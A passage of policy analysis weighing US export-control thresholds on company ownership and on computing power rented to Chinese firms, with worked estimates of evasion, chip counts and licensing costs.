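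Companies will also react to the threshold. If the listed owners of 10 of the 25 evaders above 50 percent sell down to 49 percent, a 50 percent threshold catches only 15 evaders. A 25 percent threshold still catches 40, which strengthens the case for lowering the threshold. To get below 25 percent, listed owners would have to give up much more of a company and some of their control over it.

The limit on rented computing power involves the same choice. An analyst at S&P, quoted in Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, calculates that the current limit of 12 million TPP takes only about one megawatt of electricity, so the rule will affect most data centers. If the main worry is the training of leading models, BIS could raise the limit substantially. Moonshot has discussed renting 8,000 Blackwell chips, or at least 288 million TPP. A limit of 120 million would still cover that deal but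 exempt providers that rent fewer than about 2,200 B300s to Chinese companies. However, it would also let a Chinese company that spread its rentals across unconnected providers get ten times as much computing power from each.

The cost of a low threshold also depends on how quickly BIS handles licenses. If prompt approvals cut the cost to each harmless company in the example from $2 million to $400,000, even the 10 percent threshold would be worthwhile. Covering the last 392 harmless companies would then cost about $157 million, less than the $240 million benefit. But this works only if BIS can approve harmless companies quickly without also approving evaders.
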